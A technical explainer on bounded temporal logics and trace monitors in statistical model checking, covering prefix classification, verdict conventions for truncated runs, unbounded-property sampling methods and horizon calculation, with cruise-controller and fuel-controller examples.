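# Bounded temporal logics and trace monitors in sampling-based verification

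## What does sampling-based verification check on each run?

Sampling-based verification checks systems whose behaviour varies from one execution to the next. An engineer runs the system (more often a simulation of it) many times, checks whether a required property holds on each run, and infers from the results how often it holds in general. The best-known form is statistical model checking, named after model checking, in which a program works through the states a model can reach and computes the answer without sampling. That becomes infeasible for large models. *Bayesian Statistical Model Checking with Application to Stateflow/Simulink Verification* (Zuliani, Platzer and Clarke, 2010) puts the limit of such numerical methods at about ten million to a hundred million states, and a control system with real-valued quantities such as speed or pressure can have infinitely many. Simulating such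 a system is usually much easier.

In a stochastic system, chance determines part of what happens next, such as when a sensor fails or how hard the driver ahead brakes. Each execution produces a trace, or run, which is a record of the system's states over time. For an engine, a trace might list the fuel flow, the engine speed and the condition of each sensor at every step, along with the time. Two executions from the same starting state can produce different traces, and a property such as "the fuel never cuts out" may hold on one and fail on the other. The quantity of interest is therefore the satisfaction probability, p, the probability that a random run satisfies the property.

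### The statistical model checking loop

The loop itself is short. A program draws a run, independently of the earlier ones, and decides whether that run satisfies the property φ. It adds one to the number of runs and, if the answer was yes, one to the number of successes. Then it either draws another run or stops and infers something about p. If $X_i$ is 1 when run $i$ satisfies φ and 0 when it does not, the natural estimate after $n$ runs is

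$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} X_i .$$

Each $X_i$ is a Bernoulli variable, a coin toss with unknown bias p, and the statistical problem is to estimate p.

The inference can take several forms. Younes and Simmons (2006), in *Statistical probabilistic model checking with a focus on time-bounded properties*, used hypothesis testing: the user names a threshold, say 0.99, and the procedure decides whether p lies above or below it. They could not guarantee a correct answer, but they could bound the probability of an incorrect one. Another option is to report an interval around the estimate. To get within ε of p with confidence 1 − δ, a standard bound due to Okamoto asks for

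$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

runs, which for ε = 0.01 and 95% confidence comes to 18,445. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, showed that the older Clopper–Pearson interval gives the same guarantee with at most 9,701.

Sometimes the engineer wants only an upper limit on the failure probability. *SMC-ES* (2026), a method for producing verified control policies, guarantees that if its procedure ends without finding a counterexample, the failure probability is at most ε with confidence at least 1 − δ. For example, if a system failed on more than 1% of runs, the chance of 299 clean runs in a row would be below $0.99^{299}$, which is just under 5%.

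Zuliani and colleagues tested a fuel controller for a petrol engine in which three sensors fail at random and recover after one second. If two or more sensors are down together, the controller shuts the engine off. A run satisfies the property if at no point in the first 100 seconds does the fuel flow drop to zero and stay there for a full second. After every run, their program used the verdicts so far to update its estimate of the probability that a run satisfies the property. It stopped once it was more than 99% likely that the true value lay within 0.01 of the estimate. With faults arriving on average every 3, 7 and 8 seconds in the three sensors, it stopped after 15,205 runs with an estimate of 0.356. With faults arriving on average every 30 seconds in each sensor, it stopped after 227 runs with an estimate of 0.996, because a probability near 0 or 1 takes fewer runs to estimate. In separate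 hypothesis tests on the same model, the slowest took 3,995 seconds, with about one second spent on statistics and nearly all the rest on simulation.

A claim such as "p is at least 0.99" allows for some violations, so one violating run does not refute it, unlike in ordinary model checking, where a single counterexample is enough to show that a property fails.

Sampling-based verification checks whether each run satisfies the property, and the statistics use only that true-or-false verdict. Let p be the true probability that a run satisfies the property. If the check wrongly passes a fraction a of all runs and wrongly fails a fraction b, the estimate converges to p + a − b instead of p, and drawing more runs only narrows the interval around that value. The statistical method can also be unsound. Budde and colleagues surveyed the default methods of current tools and found that, where the user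 fixes the precision and the tool chooses the number of runs, only two of ten used a method with a proven guarantee. A better interval formula would fix this problem but would not correct errors in the verdicts.

The check must also be able to reach a verdict on each run. If a property allows 5.3 seconds for something to happen and the simulation stops after two, the run may be neither a success nor a failure. Researchers write properties in temporal logic because ordinary English is too imprecise to define what counts as success.

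### Predicates and temporal operators

The smallest piece of a formula is a predicate, a statement about one moment of a trace, such as "the gap is at least 5 metres" or "the fuel flow is zero". The Boolean connectives "not", "and", "or" and "if … then" build larger formulas from predicates. "If p then q", written p → q, is false only at moments when p is true and q is false, so it holds whenever p is false, whatever q is.

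Temporal operators connect one moment with later ones. For any formulas p and q:

- G p, "always p", holds at a moment if p holds then and at every later moment.
- F p, "eventually p", holds if p holds then or at some later moment.
- p U q, "p until q", holds if q holds then or at some later moment, and p holds at every moment before that one.

"Until" is the basic operator, since the other two can be defined from it. F p is the same as "true until p", and G p is the same as "not eventually not p".

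Formulas can be nested, and the order matters. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, use GF p for a robot that must return to a place repeatedly, and FG p for a system that must eventually reach a condition and stay in it. They use G(request → F response) to require that every request is followed by a response.

That last formula shows the trouble with operators that have no time limit. If a run ends with one request still open, the response might have come a second later or never, and we can't tell which from a finite record. *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (Fischer, 2025) points out that for many formulas of this kind, no finite run is enough for a verdict.

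Putting a time interval on each operator solves this. $G_{[0,8]}\,p$ requires p at every moment from now to 8 seconds from now, and $F_{[0,2]}\,p$ requires p at some moment within the next 2 seconds. $p\,U_{[0,2]}\,q$ requires q within 2 seconds, with p holding until then. The interval is measured from the moment the operator is evaluated, not from the start of the run, so an "eventually within 2 seconds" evaluated at 3 s covers 3 s to 5 s.

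*Temporal-Logical Stochastic Processes* (Renganathan, 2026) gives a simple example with one operator and one predicate, in which the temperature in a chemical plant must always stay at or above 20 degrees over a short window. The readings 21, 23, 22, 21, 24 satisfy this requirement, while 21, 23, 19, 22, 25 violate it only because the third reading is below 20.

### The family of logics

*The Temporal Logic of Programs* (Pnueli, 1977) introduced the basis of linear temporal logic (LTL) by adapting a tense logic to reasoning about computer programs. Earlier work on correctness had mostly dealt with programs that start, compute a result and stop. Pnueli also wanted to cover operating systems, which normally keep running, and reduced the main notions of correctness to invariance ("always") and eventuality ("eventually"). LTL in its present form also has "until" and "next" operators, and it applies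 to infinite sequences of states. It describes the order of events but does not measure the time between them. Pnueli deliberately left aside the question of whether a system responds within 10 milliseconds or 10 seconds.

Metric temporal logic (MTL), due to Koymans, adds time bounds to temporal operators. Maler and Ničković's *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits* gives its main operator as a timed "until". For the interval from a to b, "p until q" holds at time t if q holds at some moment between t + a and t + b and p holds continuously up to that moment. MITL, a close relative, rules out intervals that consist of a single instant. In both logics, the basic statements are propositions that are true or false at each moment and contain no numbers.

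Bounded linear temporal logic (BLTL) requires a finite time limit on every temporal operator. Zuliani and colleagues describe it as a variant of LTL and also as a fragment of MTL, and their predicates compare a state variable with a constant. The limits measure elapsed time, not the number of simulation steps. BLTL cannot express properties of the unlimited future, but a finite run is always enough to decide whether a formula holds. The formula determines how long that run must be, and this length is called the formula's horizon.

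Signal temporal logic (STL) is for quantities that vary continuously, such as the voltages in a circuit. Maler and Nickovic (2004), in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals*, built it from a bounded part of MITL and a mapping from continuous values to propositions, so that an inequality can serve as a predicate. Their later overview gives the example of a signal whose absolute value must always stay below 6 and, whenever a trigger fires, must drop below 1 within 600 time units and stay there for at least 300. The version of STL in that overview also allows intervals with no upper bound, so some STL formulas have no finite horizon. STL is now used well beyond circuits. *Rigorous Evaluation of Microarchitectural Side-Channels with Statistical Model Checking* (2025) applies it to computer security, again with one true-or-false value for each sampled execution.

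### A cruise controller and two runs

Consider a car that follows another car on a motorway. A neural controller, that is, a neural network that chooses the car's acceleration and braking from its observations, has to keep a safe gap. Chance enters through the behaviour of the car in front and through noise in the sensors. Let d be the gap in metres, and let a logger record d once a second from 0 to 8 s. The required property φ has two parts:

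$$\varphi_1 = G_{[0,8]}\,(d \ge 5)$$

$$\varphi_2 = G_{[0,6]}\,\big(d < 10 \;\rightarrow\; F_{[0,2]}\,(d \ge 12)\big)$$

The first part means that the gap is at least 5 m throughout the 8 seconds. The second means that, at every moment in the first 6 seconds, if the gap is below 10 m, it reaches at least 12 m within 2 seconds. A run satisfies φ if it satisfies both. The outer limit in φ₂ is 6 rather than 8 because the record ends at 8 s and a gap below 10 m is allowed 2 seconds to recover. Every operator has a finite limit and every predicate is an inequality, so φ is a formula of both BLTL and STL.

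Here are two runs, which differ in a single reading:

| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A, d (m) | 14 | 12 | 9 | 7 | 12.5 | 13 | 11 | 10.5 | 12 |
| Run B, d (m) | 14 | 12 | 9 | 7 | 11.5 | 13 | 11 | 10.5 | 12 |

We treat the nine readings as the whole of each run. In run A the smallest gap is 7 m, at 3 s, so φ₁ holds. We check φ₂ at each moment from 0 to 6 s. At 0, 1, 4, 5 and 6 s the gap is at least 10 m, so the "if … then" holds automatically. At 2 s the gap is 9 m, and the window from 2 to 4 s contains the readings 9, 7 and 12.5. The last is at least 12, so the car recovers in time. At 3 s the gap is 7 m, and the window from 3 to 5 s contains 7, 12.5 and 13, so the car again recovers in time. Run A therefore satisfies φ.

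Run B also satisfies φ₁, since its smallest gap is also 7 m. But φ₂ fails at 2 s, because the gaps in that window are 9, 7 and 11.5 m, all below 12 m, so φ fails too. The gap reaches 13 m only at 5 s, three seconds after it first fell below 10 m. The alarm at 3 s satisfies the requirement because its window includes 5 s.

Run B also shows how an informal check can easily go wrong. Someone who measures "recovers within 2 seconds" from the smallest gap would start at 3 s, find a gap of 13 m at 5 s, and pass the run. But φ₂ requires recovery within 2 seconds of every moment when the gap is below 10 m, and the gap at 2 s has not recovered by 4 s, so the run fails. If many runs look like B, the two readings give quite different values of p, and the statistics would not show that the checker had used the wrong one.

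Even a correct verdict omits the margin by which a run passes or fails. At 4 s, run A clears the 12 m mark by half a metre and run B misses it by half a metre, yet A counts as a success and B as a failure. A run in which the car hits the one in front at 4 s gets the same "false" as run B, and a run in which the gap never drops below 30 m gets the same "true" as run A. A thousand narrow passes and a thousand comfortable ones would both give an estimate of 1. Renganathan's alternative is to record a robustness score on each run, a signed number for the margin by which the run satisfies or violates the formula. The distribution of these scores holds more information than the satisfaction probability alone, because its average describes the typical margin and its lower tail describes the risk of a severe violation.

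## Which properties can a finite run settle?

A checker can count a recorded run as a success or failure only if the recorded part determines whether the formula holds, however the run would have continued. Whether a finite recording can do this depends on the formula.

### Good, bad and ugly prefixes

A prefix is a finite beginning of a run. Kupferman and Vardi gave the standard definitions of bad and good prefixes in 2001. A prefix is bad for a property if every continuation of the run violates the property, and good if every continuation satisfies it. Extending a bad prefix gives another bad prefix, and the same holds for good ones, so a checker can stop at the first one it finds.

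Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2007), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, built a three-valued version of LTL on these definitions. A formula is true on a good prefix, false on a bad prefix and inconclusive on any other. They argued that two truth values are misleading, because a tester needs to know whether a run has established a property or has merely not violated it yet.

The formula Gp, "always p", has bad prefixes but no good ones. A run violates Gp as soon as p is false, but even if p has held for a million steps, it could be false at the next. Fp, "eventually p", has good prefixes but no bad ones. A run satisfies Fp as soon as p is true, and until then p could still become true later.

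A finite run can satisfy or violate "not p until init". Bauer and colleagues took their example from C++, which leaves open the order in which a program sets up its static objects before its main routine starts, so a thread that starts too early may use a lock that does not exist yet. Let p mean that a thread starts and init that the set-up is complete. If a thread starts first, the prefix is bad. If the set-up finishes first, the prefix is good, and threads may start freely from then on. Until one of these happens, the verdict is inconclusive. The formula also requires init to happen eventually, so a program that hangs forever before either event violates it, although no finite part of that run is a bad prefix.

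GFp, which means "p holds infinitely often", has neither good nor bad prefixes, because after any finite run p might keep recurring or never occur again. The same is true of G(request → F response). Even if the run ends with every request answered, a later request might never get a response.

Bauer and colleagues call a prefix "ugly" if no finite extension of it is good or bad, so a monitor can never reach a verdict. For GFp even the empty prefix is ugly, and monitoring is pointless. With other formulas, the prefix can become ugly during the run. For example, if the formula is "p holds at the second moment, or p recurs for ever", the prefix is good if p holds at the second moment. If it doesn't, only GFp is left, and the monitor will never reach a verdict.

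These definitions cover every conceivable continuation, including ones that the system could never produce. A car with a top speed of 200 km/h will never reach 300, but no finite record is a good prefix for "the speed always stays below 300", because the definition includes continuations in which the car does reach 300. Sampling methods for unbounded properties avoid this limit by using knowledge about the system.

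Verdicts on the parts of a formula do not determine the verdict on the whole. Before anything has happened, "eventually p" and "never p" are both inconclusive, but "eventually p or never p" is true of every run. Bauer and colleagues therefore defined the three values by evaluating the formula in ordinary LTL on all infinite continuations, and they built their monitor as an automaton from the entire formula. *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2024) later gave an inductive definition that does not rely on ordinary LTL.

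### Safety, co-safety and monitorable properties

A property is a safety property if every run that violates it has a bad prefix, so a violation always shows up in finite time. It is a co-safety property if every run that satisfies it has a good prefix. Gp is a safety property, Fp and "not p until init" are co-safety properties, and GFp is neither. A formula with a finite time limit on every operator is both a safety and a co-safety property, since every run has a good or a bad prefix by the time it reaches the formula's horizon.

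Sampling needs to determine both when a run satisfies a property and when it violates it. A finite simulated run can show that the system violates a safety property such as Gp, but not that it satisfies one. The reverse is true of Fp.

Bauer and colleagues argue that monitoring is not limited to safety properties, as many people have assumed. Following Pnueli and Zaks, they call a formula monitorable if it has no ugly prefix, which means that a verdict is still possible at every point of every run. All safety properties are monitorable. If a prefix u is undecided, some continuation of u violates the property, and the violating run has a bad prefix because this is a safety property. That bad prefix must extend beyond u, since u would otherwise already be decided, so a verdict is still possible after u. The same argument with good prefixes shows that all co-safety properties are monitorable.

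Some formulas outside both classes are monitorable too. The example in the paper is

$$\big((p \lor q)\; U\; r\big) \;\lor\; G\,p$$

Let p mean that a drone is on main power, q that it is on backup power and r that it has landed. The formula requires the drone to stay on one of its two power sources until it lands, or to stay on main power for ever. A drone that flies on main power for ever satisfies the formula without producing a good prefix, so this is not a co-safety property. A drone that flies on backup power for ever violates the formula without producing a bad prefix, so it is not a safety property. No prefix is ugly, though, because at any undecided moment a landing would make the prefix good, and a loss of both power sources in the air would make it bad.

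When a property is monitorable, a verdict always remains possible, but the monitor may never reach one. For both of the endless flights, the monitor returns "inconclusive" at every step, although one flight satisfies the formula and the other violates it. If the formula were a safety property, "inconclusive" at every step would mean that the flight satisfies it.

Bauer and colleagues tested their method on a published collection of 447 temporal-logic specifications, which Dwyer and colleagues had gathered for a survey of common specification patterns. The collection labels 108 of them as LTL, and 97 of those were usable. For 43 of the 97, the monitor shrank to a single state that can only output "inconclusive". (The paper elsewhere gives this number as 44, but it also counts 54 formulas with working monitors, which fits 43.) The other 54 were all monitorable. No finite run could therefore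 settle about 44% of the usable requirements, which came from real design work. The share could be lower for simulator requirements, which may well include more time limits.

### Forcing a verdict when the run stops

A statistical checker needs a yes or no verdict for every run, so tools adopt a convention for undecided runs. Different conventions often give different verdicts on the same run.

One option is to treat the record as the whole run. Fp then fails if p has not occurred by the last moment, and Gp holds if p held throughout. This suits runs that actually end, such as a completed plan or business process. De Giacomo and Vardi studied this reading in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (2013) and showed that it can express less than one might expect. One example follows from the definitions. At the last moment of a run, "eventually p" can only mean "p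 now", so GFp and FGp are each true exactly when p holds at that moment. "The robot keeps returning to the charger" and "the robot ends up staying at the charger" therefore both mean only that the robot is at the charger when the recording stops.

A simulation that runs out of time is different, because its record covers only part of the run. *Reasoning with Temporal Logic on Truncated Paths* (Eisner, Fisman and colleagues, 2003) addresses this case. It defines a truncated path as a finite path that may be incomplete, and names simulation and hardware resets among the sources of such paths. A requirement that is still open at the cut-off counts as met under the weak view and unmet under the strong view. Eisner and colleagues point out that a user might want to specify that a test runs long enough to discharge every outstanding obligation, which calls for the strong view.

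The weak view's verdict can also depend on how a formula is worded. G(p ∨ F false) is equivalent to Gp, because "eventually false" can never hold. But on a truncated run, the weak view treats any unfulfilled "eventually" as still open, even an impossible one, so it passes a run on which p has failed. Bauer and colleagues use this formula to show that a prefix can be bad without being "informative", Kupferman and Vardi's term for a prefix that contains the full explanation of the violation. They recommend that monitors detect bad prefixes, which do not depend on the formula's wording.

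Padding is another convention, in which the checker repeats the last recorded state forever and evaluates the formula on the result. For Fp and Gp this agrees with the finite-trace reading. With physical quantities, however, padding can add behaviour that the system would not have shown. Suppose a car's record stops at 8 s, when the gap d is 12 m and shrinking by 4 m every second. Padding keeps d at 12 m, and the run passes $G_{[0,10]}\,(d \ge 5)$. At the same closing speed, the gap would have been 4 m at 10 s, which violates the formula.

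Bounded model checking, which examines all runs of a model up to a certain length, uses a sound technique related to padding. It relies on the fact that a finite-state system that returns to an earlier state can repeat the same loop forever. Bauer and colleagues warn against using this technique to monitor a running system. An observer usually sees only some of the variables, so the system may be in a different state even when the observed values repeat.

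Here is what each convention makes of four undecided records:

| Formula | Record so far | Three-valued | Finite trace | Weak | Strong | Padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gp | p at every moment | inconclusive | true | true | false | true |
| Fp | p at no moment | inconclusive | false | true | false | false |
| GFp | p only at the last moment | inconclusive | true | true | false | true |
| not p until init | neither p nor init | inconclusive | false | true | false | false |

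### How the cut-off biases an estimate

Suppose half of all runs enter a dead end in which p can never occur. In the other half, p has a 1% chance of occurring each second until it does. The true probability of "eventually p" is then 0.5.

An engineer estimates the probability of "eventually p" by simulating many runs and stopping each after a fixed time. If undecided runs count as failures, as under the finite-trace reading, the strong view and padding, the estimate converges to 0.20 with a cut-off at 50 s, 0.32 at 100 s and 0.48 at 300 s. If they count as successes, as under the weak view, it converges to 1 at every cut-off, because "eventually p" has no bad prefixes and so no run can fail. Discarding undecided runs also gives 1, since only successes are left.

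With 18,445 runs of 100 s each, and undecided runs counted as failures, Okamoto's bound would give an interval of roughly 0.31 to 0.33, which is narrow but far from the true value. Such data do support a range for the probability, from the share of runs with a good prefix to one minus the share with a bad prefix. At 100 s this range is 0.32 to 1, before any allowance for sampling error.

The figure of 0.32 is a good estimate of $F_{[0,100]}\,p$, "p within 100 seconds", and is wrong only as an estimate of Fp, so the simplest remedy is to put the time limit into the property. *RECREG* (2026), a reinforcement-learning method that intervenes to keep an agent safe, does this by sampling paths of H steps to estimate the probability of reaching an unsafe state within that limit. It uses the same kind of bound to choose the number of paths. When the paths come from a learned model of the system,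 the worst-case error grows linearly with H.

### Sampling when there is no time limit

Without knowledge of the system, sampling cannot answer questions that have no time limit, such as whether a protocol ever completes. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues explain why with a coin in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026). The probability of eventually getting heads is 1 if heads has any chance on each toss and 0 if it has none. After any finite number of tails, either value is still possible.

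This problem does not arise for bounded properties, and an engineer who can only watch runs still gets a statistical guarantee. Every method for unbounded properties needs some extra information, and most of the research has tried to reduce how much. The usual setting is a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state.

Sen, Viswanathan and Agha proposed the first solution in 2005, for properties of the form "p until q". Their procedure simulates a run and checks whether q is still reachable from the current state by starting a second batch of simulations there. Those could also go on for ever, so each stops with a small fixed probability at every step. If the second batch indicates that q is unreachable, the original run stops and counts as a failure.

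The weak point is the dead-end test, which must distinguish a probability of zero from a small one. *A bounded statistical approach for model checking of unbounded until properties* (He et al., 2010) identified two drawbacks. The test is valid only for models without loops, and only with a suitable value for a parameter that the user must supply and is unlikely to get right. The restriction on loops removes most of the benefit, since a run through a finite model without loops cannot be longer than the number of states.

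Younes, Clarke and Zuliani (2010), in *Statistical verification of probabilistic properties with unbounded until*, proposed two solutions. The first works out in advance from which states q is unreachable, which requires knowing the graph of possible transitions. The second stops every run with some probability at each step and reweights the results to correct for the runs it cut short. How small that probability must be depends on the second-largest eigenvalue of the chain's transition matrix, and Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019), in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, note that computing this eigenvalue is as hard as the original problem. Daca, Henzinger and colleagues (2017), in *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties*, got a wrong answer when they used a stopping probability of 0.001 on a chain with 41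 states.

### Detecting that a run is stuck

Daca and colleagues need only a lower bound, $p_{\min}$, on the smallest transition probability in the chain. Their method relies on the fact that, with probability 1, a run of a finite Markov chain eventually enters a closed set of states, which it can never leave and in which it visits every state infinitely often. If a run is in a closed set that contains no goal state, it will never reach the goal, so the simulation can stop.

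The difficulty is telling from a finite run whether a set of states is closed. In the paper's example, a run keeps moving between two states, t and u, without reaching the goal. If there is a rare transition from t or u to the goal, the run will eventually take it, so the overall probability of reaching the goal is 1 rather than 0.5. Suppose every transition in the chain has a probability of at least 0.01. After a run has left both t and u four times without escaping, the chance of having missed an exit is at most $0.99^4$, or 96%, so there is almost no evidence that the pair is closed. After 500 times, the chance is at most $0.99^{500}$, or 0.7%, and the method can treat the pair as closed with 99% confidence.

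A run may linger in several sets before it reaches a closed one, and each of them is another chance for a mistake. The method therefore becomes stricter as it goes along. For the i-th set that looks closed, it requires the run to visit each state at least

$$k_i = \frac{i - \log_2 \delta}{-\log_2 (1 - p_{\min})}$$

times. This limits the chance of error on the i-th set to $\delta/2^i$, and these chances add up to at most δ over the whole run. With $p_{\min} = 0.01$ and δ = 0.001, the first set takes about 757 visits to each state, and every later one takes 69 more.

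If a run reaches the goal, the "yes" is certain. A "no" is wrong with probability at most δ, so on average the estimate is at most δ below the true value and never above it.

The same idea covers all of LTL. Every run visits every state of its closed set infinitely often, so GFp holds if the closed set contains a state where p is true. A monitor can never give a verdict on GFp, but with $p_{\min}$ a sampled run can settle it at a chosen confidence level. For more complicated formulas, the method tracks the run and an automaton for the formula together.

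In the experiments, the method was fast when runs quickly reached the goal or a small closed set. On a grid model with 750 million states, it took 5.8 seconds, compared with 109 seconds for random stopping, while the methods that analyse the whole graph ran out of memory. The method was much slower with large closed sets. On an artificial chain of 6,002 states with closed sets of 500 states each, it took 431 seconds, compared with under 4 seconds for Younes and colleagues' graph-based method.

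Budde and colleagues point out that this method also needs more memory. Ordinary statistical model checking uses a constant amount, but this method has to store the states that a run has visited, which could be every state in the model. They instead assume that every closed set of states without a goal consists of a single state, so a run can end when its only possible step leads back to the same state. This assumption holds for most models in the standard collections.

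Later work has extended these methods to Markov decision processes, in which someone chooses an action in each state and the goal is to find the highest probability those choices can achieve. Ashok and colleagues still rely on $p_{\min}$. An earlier algorithm with the same kind of guarantee could take longer than the age of the universe on a chain of 12 states, whereas theirs often gave reasonably precise results within minutes.

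Kueffner and colleagues then found a mistake in six of the seven earlier methods they surveyed. These methods take some samples, compute an interval and take more samples if the interval is too wide. Each new interval uses the full error allowance again, so the total chance of error can exceed that allowance. Kueffner and colleagues replaced these intervals with confidence sequences, which are series of intervals that all hold at once with the stated confidence, however long the sampling goes on. On average, their tool needed one-fiftieth as many samples as the previous best method. But it must still be given the possible transitions, or learn them first using a lower bound like $p_{\min}$.

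### Neural controllers in a simulator

Someone who tests a neural controller usually has none of this information. Daca and colleagues mention two common sources for $p_{\min}$: known reaction rates in chemistry, and models written in a language such as PRISM, where the probabilities appear in the model's source. Nobody has written down the states and transition probabilities for a neural network that drives a simulated car. The behaviour comes from the network's weights, the physics code and a random-number generator.

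The assumptions behind the method also fail. It has to recognise when a run returns to a state it has visited before, but a simulated car has a real-valued position and speed, and practically never returns to exactly the same values. With continuous sensor noise, each individual next state has probability zero, so $p_{\min}$ has no positive value. A digital computer makes everything finite in principle, but the number of visits needed can still be far too large. If the noise generator picked one of $2^{32}$ equally likely values at each step, and each led to a different state, it would take about 20 billion visits to every state in a set to be 99% sure that the set is closed.

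An engineer could group similar states into cells and treat the cells as a finite model, an approach Kueffner and colleagues mention for continuous systems. The result then has to allow for the error the grouping introduces. Bounding that error requires knowing how differently the controller can behave from two points in the same cell, which is hard to establish for a large network.

Some simulators end the episode when the car crashes or arrives, which makes the outcome final. A run that reaches either event therefore settles whether "the car eventually arrives" is true. If the computing budget runs out while the car is still driving, the property stays undecided, and for such runs it needs a time limit.

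## How does a bounded formula fix the length of a run and become a monitor?

If every temporal operator in a formula has a time limit, an engineer can calculate from the formula alone how long each simulation has to be. The calculation follows the formula's structure, so it starts from the exact definition of BLTL.

### The grammar and semantics of BLTL

Zuliani and colleagues build every BLTL formula from five forms:

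$$\varphi ::= y \sim v \;\mid\; \varphi_1 \lor \varphi_2 \;\mid\; \varphi_1 \land \varphi_2 \;\mid\; \lnot \varphi_1 \;\mid\; \varphi_1\,U_{[0,t]}\,\varphi_2$$

Here y is a state variable such as the gap d, v is a constant, ∼ is one of ≥, ≤ and =, and t is a time limit of zero or more. Everything else is an abbreviation. "Eventually" and "always" are defined from "until" as before, d < 10 is short for ¬(d ≥ 10), and p → q is short for ¬p ∨ q. The cruise-controller property from the first section therefore fits the grammar.

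A trace is a sequence of pairs $(s_0,t_0), (s_1,t_1), \ldots$, where $s_i$ is a state and $t_i$ is the time the system spends in it. The duration is positive while quantities such as speed or fuel flow change continuously, and zero when the controller switches from one mode to another. The clock time at which a state begins is the sum of all earlier durations. If $\sigma^k$ is the part of the trace σ from state k onwards, then:

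- $\sigma^k$ satisfies y ∼ v if the value of y in state $s_k$ does.
- "Not", "and" and "or" have their usual meanings.
- $\sigma^k$ satisfies $\varphi_1\,U_{[0,t]}\,\varphi_2$ if there is some i ≥ 0 for which $t_k + \dots + t_{k+i-1} \le t$, $\sigma^{k+i}$ satisfies φ₂, and $\sigma^{k+j}$ satisfies φ₁ for every j from 0 to i − 1.

The definition covers only the states listed in the trace, so a trace can satisfy "the gap is always at least 5 m" even if the gap dips below 5 m between two listed states.

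### Calculating the horizon

Zuliani and colleagues calculate the horizon h(φ) from the inside of the formula outwards, by a rule they credit to Maler and Nickovic:

$$h(y \sim v) = 0, \qquad h(\lnot\varphi_1) = h(\varphi_1)$$

$$h(\varphi_1 \lor \varphi_2) = h(\varphi_1 \land \varphi_2) = \max\big(h(\varphi_1), h(\varphi_2)\big)$$

$$h(\varphi_1\,U_{[0,t]}\,\varphi_2) = t + \max\big(h(\varphi_1), h(\varphi_2)\big)$$

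Evaluating a predicate requires only the current state. Two formulas joined by "and" or "or" start at the same moment, so the longer of their horizons is enough for both. An "until" with time bound t can delay the evaluation of its parts by up to t, so its horizon is t plus the horizon required for its parts. "Eventually" and "always" follow the same rule because both are defined in terms of "until".

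In the cruise controller's property, the first part, $G_{[0,8]}\,(d \ge 5)$, has a horizon of 8 + 0 = 8 s. In the second part, $F_{[0,2]}\,(d \ge 12)$ has a horizon of 2 s. The "if … then" around it has a horizon of 2 s, the larger of its two sides' horizons (0 and 2 s), and the outer $G_{[0,6]}$ adds 6 s, which makes 8 s. The whole property therefore has a horizon of 8 s, the same as the length of the two recorded runs.

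Zuliani and colleagues prove that this length is enough. Their lemma states that if two traces agree on every state that begins no later than h(φ), and on how long each of those states lasts, then either both traces satisfy φ or neither does, however they differ afterwards. Any recording that runs past the horizon is therefore a good or a bad prefix.

The proof is by induction on the structure of the formula. A predicate depends only on the current state, which the two traces share. A formula made with "not", "and" or "or" has a horizon at least as long as that of each part, so the traces agree for long enough to give each part, and therefore the whole formula, the same truth value on both. For $\varphi_1\,U_{[0,t]}\,\varphi_2$, the state at which $\varphi_2$ holds must begin within $t$. The traces still agree for at least $h(\varphi_2)$ from that state, because the horizon rule adds $t$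 to the horizons of the parts, so $\varphi_2$ has the same truth value there on both traces. The same argument covers $\varphi_1$ at every earlier state.

The simulation should run past the horizon because a mode switch takes no time. For example, an engine might be required to restart within 2 seconds, and the controller might switch to its restart mode at exactly 2 s. The states before and after the switch both begin at 2 s, but only the second satisfies the requirement. A simulation that stopped at the first of these states would miss the second.

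The horizon limits the simulated time but not the number of steps. If successive steps lasted a half, a quarter, an eighth of a second and so on, the simulation would never reach even a one-second horizon. A simple model of a bouncing ball behaves like this, because each bounce is shorter than the previous one by a fixed factor. Zuliani and colleagues rule out such traces by requiring time to diverge, meaning that the step durations in every trace add up to infinity. Every run then passes the horizon after finitely many steps.

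In some bounded logics, the horizon depends on the run as well as the formula. *Rewrite-Based Statistical Model Checking of WMTL*, by Bulychev, David and colleagues, uses a logic whose limits can apply to growing quantities other than time, such as the energy a device has used. The logic also has a "next" operator, which refers to the following state however long the system takes to reach it, so no fixed number of seconds is always long enough.

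Mission-time LTL (MLTL), a relative of BLTL, counts time in whole steps and allows intervals that begin later than zero. *Formalizing MLTL Formula Progression in Isabelle/HOL* (Kosaian, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the NASA team for the Lunar Gateway's Vehicle System Manager chose MLTL for its requirements after surveying the available tools. MLTL gives a true-or-false value even on traces too short to cover the formula's horizon, sometimes with surprising results. If p held at all five steps of a recording, $G_{[0,8]}\,p$ is false but $G_{[6,8]}\,p$ is true, because an "always" whose interval starts after the end of the trace holds automatically. Such conventions make no difference on traces that cover the horizon.

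### The fuel controller

The property in the fuel-controller study is

$$\lnot F_{[0,100]}\,G_{[0,1]}\,(\text{fuel flow} = 0)$$

The inner "always" has a horizon of 1 s, the "eventually" adds 100 s, and "not" adds nothing, so each run must cover 101 s. The extra second is needed because a stoppage that begins at 100 s counts as a violation only if it lasts until 101 s.

The model comes with Simulink, a widely used engineering simulation package. Its control logic has 24 discrete modes, and nonlinear equations describe the engine. Zuliani and colleagues added random faults to three sensors, which measure exhaust oxygen, engine speed and manifold pressure. Nothing else in the model is random, since the throttle follows a fixed, repeating pattern, so the three fault rates determine the satisfaction probability p.

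They first tested whether p was above or below a threshold. After each run, their program calculated the Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the results so far are if p is above the threshold than if it is below. It stopped when the factor rose above 1,000 or fell below 1/1,000, which kept the probability of a wrong answer to at most 0.001. These are the results on a desktop computer:

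| Average time between faults in the three sensors (s) | Is p above 0.9? | Is p above 0.99? |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 7, 8 | no: 8 runs, 21 s | no: 2 runs, 5 s |
| 10, 8, 9 | no: 710 runs, 1,738 s | no: 8 runs, 21 s |
| 20, 10, 20 | yes: 44 runs, 100 s | no: 1,626 runs, 3,995 s |
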